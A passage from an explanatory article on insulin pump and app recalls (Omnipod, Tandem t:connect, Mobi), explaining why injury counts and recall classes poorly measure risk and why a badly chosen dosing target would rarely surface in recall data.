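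Insulet announced another recall in May, for a tear just above the skin. It affected older Omnipod models as well as Omnipod 5. A second FDA *Insulin Pump Recall* notice lists 24 serious injuries and no deaths as of May 20. Users might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin. Insulet again replaced the pods.

### Power supply and user interface

In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app because the app kept crashing and the phone's operating system kept restarting it. Each restart increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the insulin pump's battery until the pump shut down. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) lists 85,863 copies of the app, and Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reports 224 injuries.

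Tandem's first fix, version 2.7.1, was available in March. In August, the company told customers that some batteries were still draining, and it then released version 2.8.2. In October, it asked users to delete and reinstall the app. Laboratory testing of the dosing algorithm would not have revealed a fault at any stage.

The Omnipod 5 app for Android phones, introduced in 2022, could miss a decimal point if it was the first character typed, so a user who meant to take .5 units could request 5. Insulet fixed the fault with an app update. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the extra 4.5 units would lower it by 180 mg/dL. Even if the controller immediately stopped a background rate of one unit an hour, it would take 4.5 hours to withhold that much insulin.

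Instructions are also part of a device's interface. In January 2026, Tandem recalled a Czech user guide containing an instruction to check that the infusion set was connected to the body at a step where it should have been disconnected. According to the FDA record, following this instruction could deliver insulin unintentionally and cause low blood sugar. The remedy was a corrected guide.

### What injury counts can't show

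The injury counts don't support a ranking of these failures. Under US reporting rules, an injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The 1,248 Mobi injuries may therefore range from a short hospital visit to near-fatal ketoacidosis.

An injury count is also a poor measure of risk without knowing how many people used the device and for how long. The Omnipod recall in March covered 1,240,115 pods, with one reported injury for every 2,600 pods. The app recall had one for every 383 copies. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because a pod lasts up to three days, while an app may run for months. If people had worn every recalled pod for three full days, they would have had 4.7 injuries per 100 person-years, over about 10,200 years of use. Some of those pods were probably never worn, so the rate among users could be higher.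 The risk from a torn pod is unknown because nobody knows how many were torn.

Dividing the Libre injuries by three million would give a misleading rate, because that figure covers only American sensors, while the injuries include some in other countries, where all seven deaths occurred.

The cause of each injury is also often uncertain. People with type 1 diabetes sometimes go to the hospital with high glucose even when their equipment works. If 100,000 people use a pump and 3% of them need such treatment each year whatever pump they have, there will be about 58 cases a week. Any of these could look like a device failure if the pump had been recalled. The FDA describes injuries as "associated with" a fault, and it warns in its database that even the official cause of a recall may change until the recall is closed.

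Publicity also affects how many injuries are reported. When Insulet announced the March recall, it knew of 18 serious cases, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insulet recalls certain Omnipod 5 pumps over insulin leak risks*. Five weeks later the count was 476, because Insulet had added more lots to the recall in April and many users had just learned of a possible explanation for recent problems. Reported injuries linked to the Libre sensors rose from the 736 in an FDA alert to 860 in under eight weeks, while the number of deaths stayed at seven. Other injuries are probably never reported to the FDA because the user threw the device away or blamed a meal.

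A recall's class does not indicate how many devices it affects. The recall for the Control-IQ+ defect in 85 pumps was Class I. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) reports that a later software defect in pumps with the same controller affected 122,958 units. That recall was Class II, which the FDA uses when serious harm is unlikely.

These reports still help show how devices fail. A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, and the complaints about draining batteries after version 2.7.1 showed that a fix had not worked.

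### Whether a badly chosen goal would appear

Recalls work well for devices that depart from their design. When a pump stops working, it records an alarm code and a time, and investigators can compare faulty lots with sound ones. A controller with a badly chosen target works as designed in every unit, so investigators have no error code or faulty lot to examine.

The harm would also look like an ordinary complication of diabetes. If 100,000 people used a controller whose target was a little too high, and the share who developed retinopathy each year rose from 2% to 2.4%, there would be 400 extra cases a year, close to the number of injuries in the March Omnipod recall. But eye doctors would see 2,400 patients with retinopathy and couldn't tell which 400 were the extra cases. Most would have had diabetes for many years, so doctors and patients would blame the disease or the patient's habits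 and have no reason to file a report about the pump. If someone did investigate, the pump's log might not help, because the US rule does not require the log to include the target.

A target that was too low would be somewhat easier to detect, because people connect severe lows with insulin. But a rise from two severe lows per 100 person-years to three would be hard to notice, because the reports already include lows caused by missed meals, exercise and mistaken doses. Only a very bad goal, such as a target of 60 mg/dL, would be likely to cause enough sudden emergencies to trigger a recall.

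The absence of goals from the table is therefore very weak evidence that manufacturers have chosen them well. For example, doctors concluded from guidelines and glucose data, rather than injury reports, that the 780G's lowest target was too high for pregnant women.

The Mobi recall comes closest to showing a bad goal. The false detections were a malfunction, but the pump was designed to stop insulin until someone responded. This design put avoiding pumping against a blockage ahead of keeping a person supplied with insulin. That choice would have done little harm with a perfect detector, and it became visible only because the detector failed often enough to injure people.
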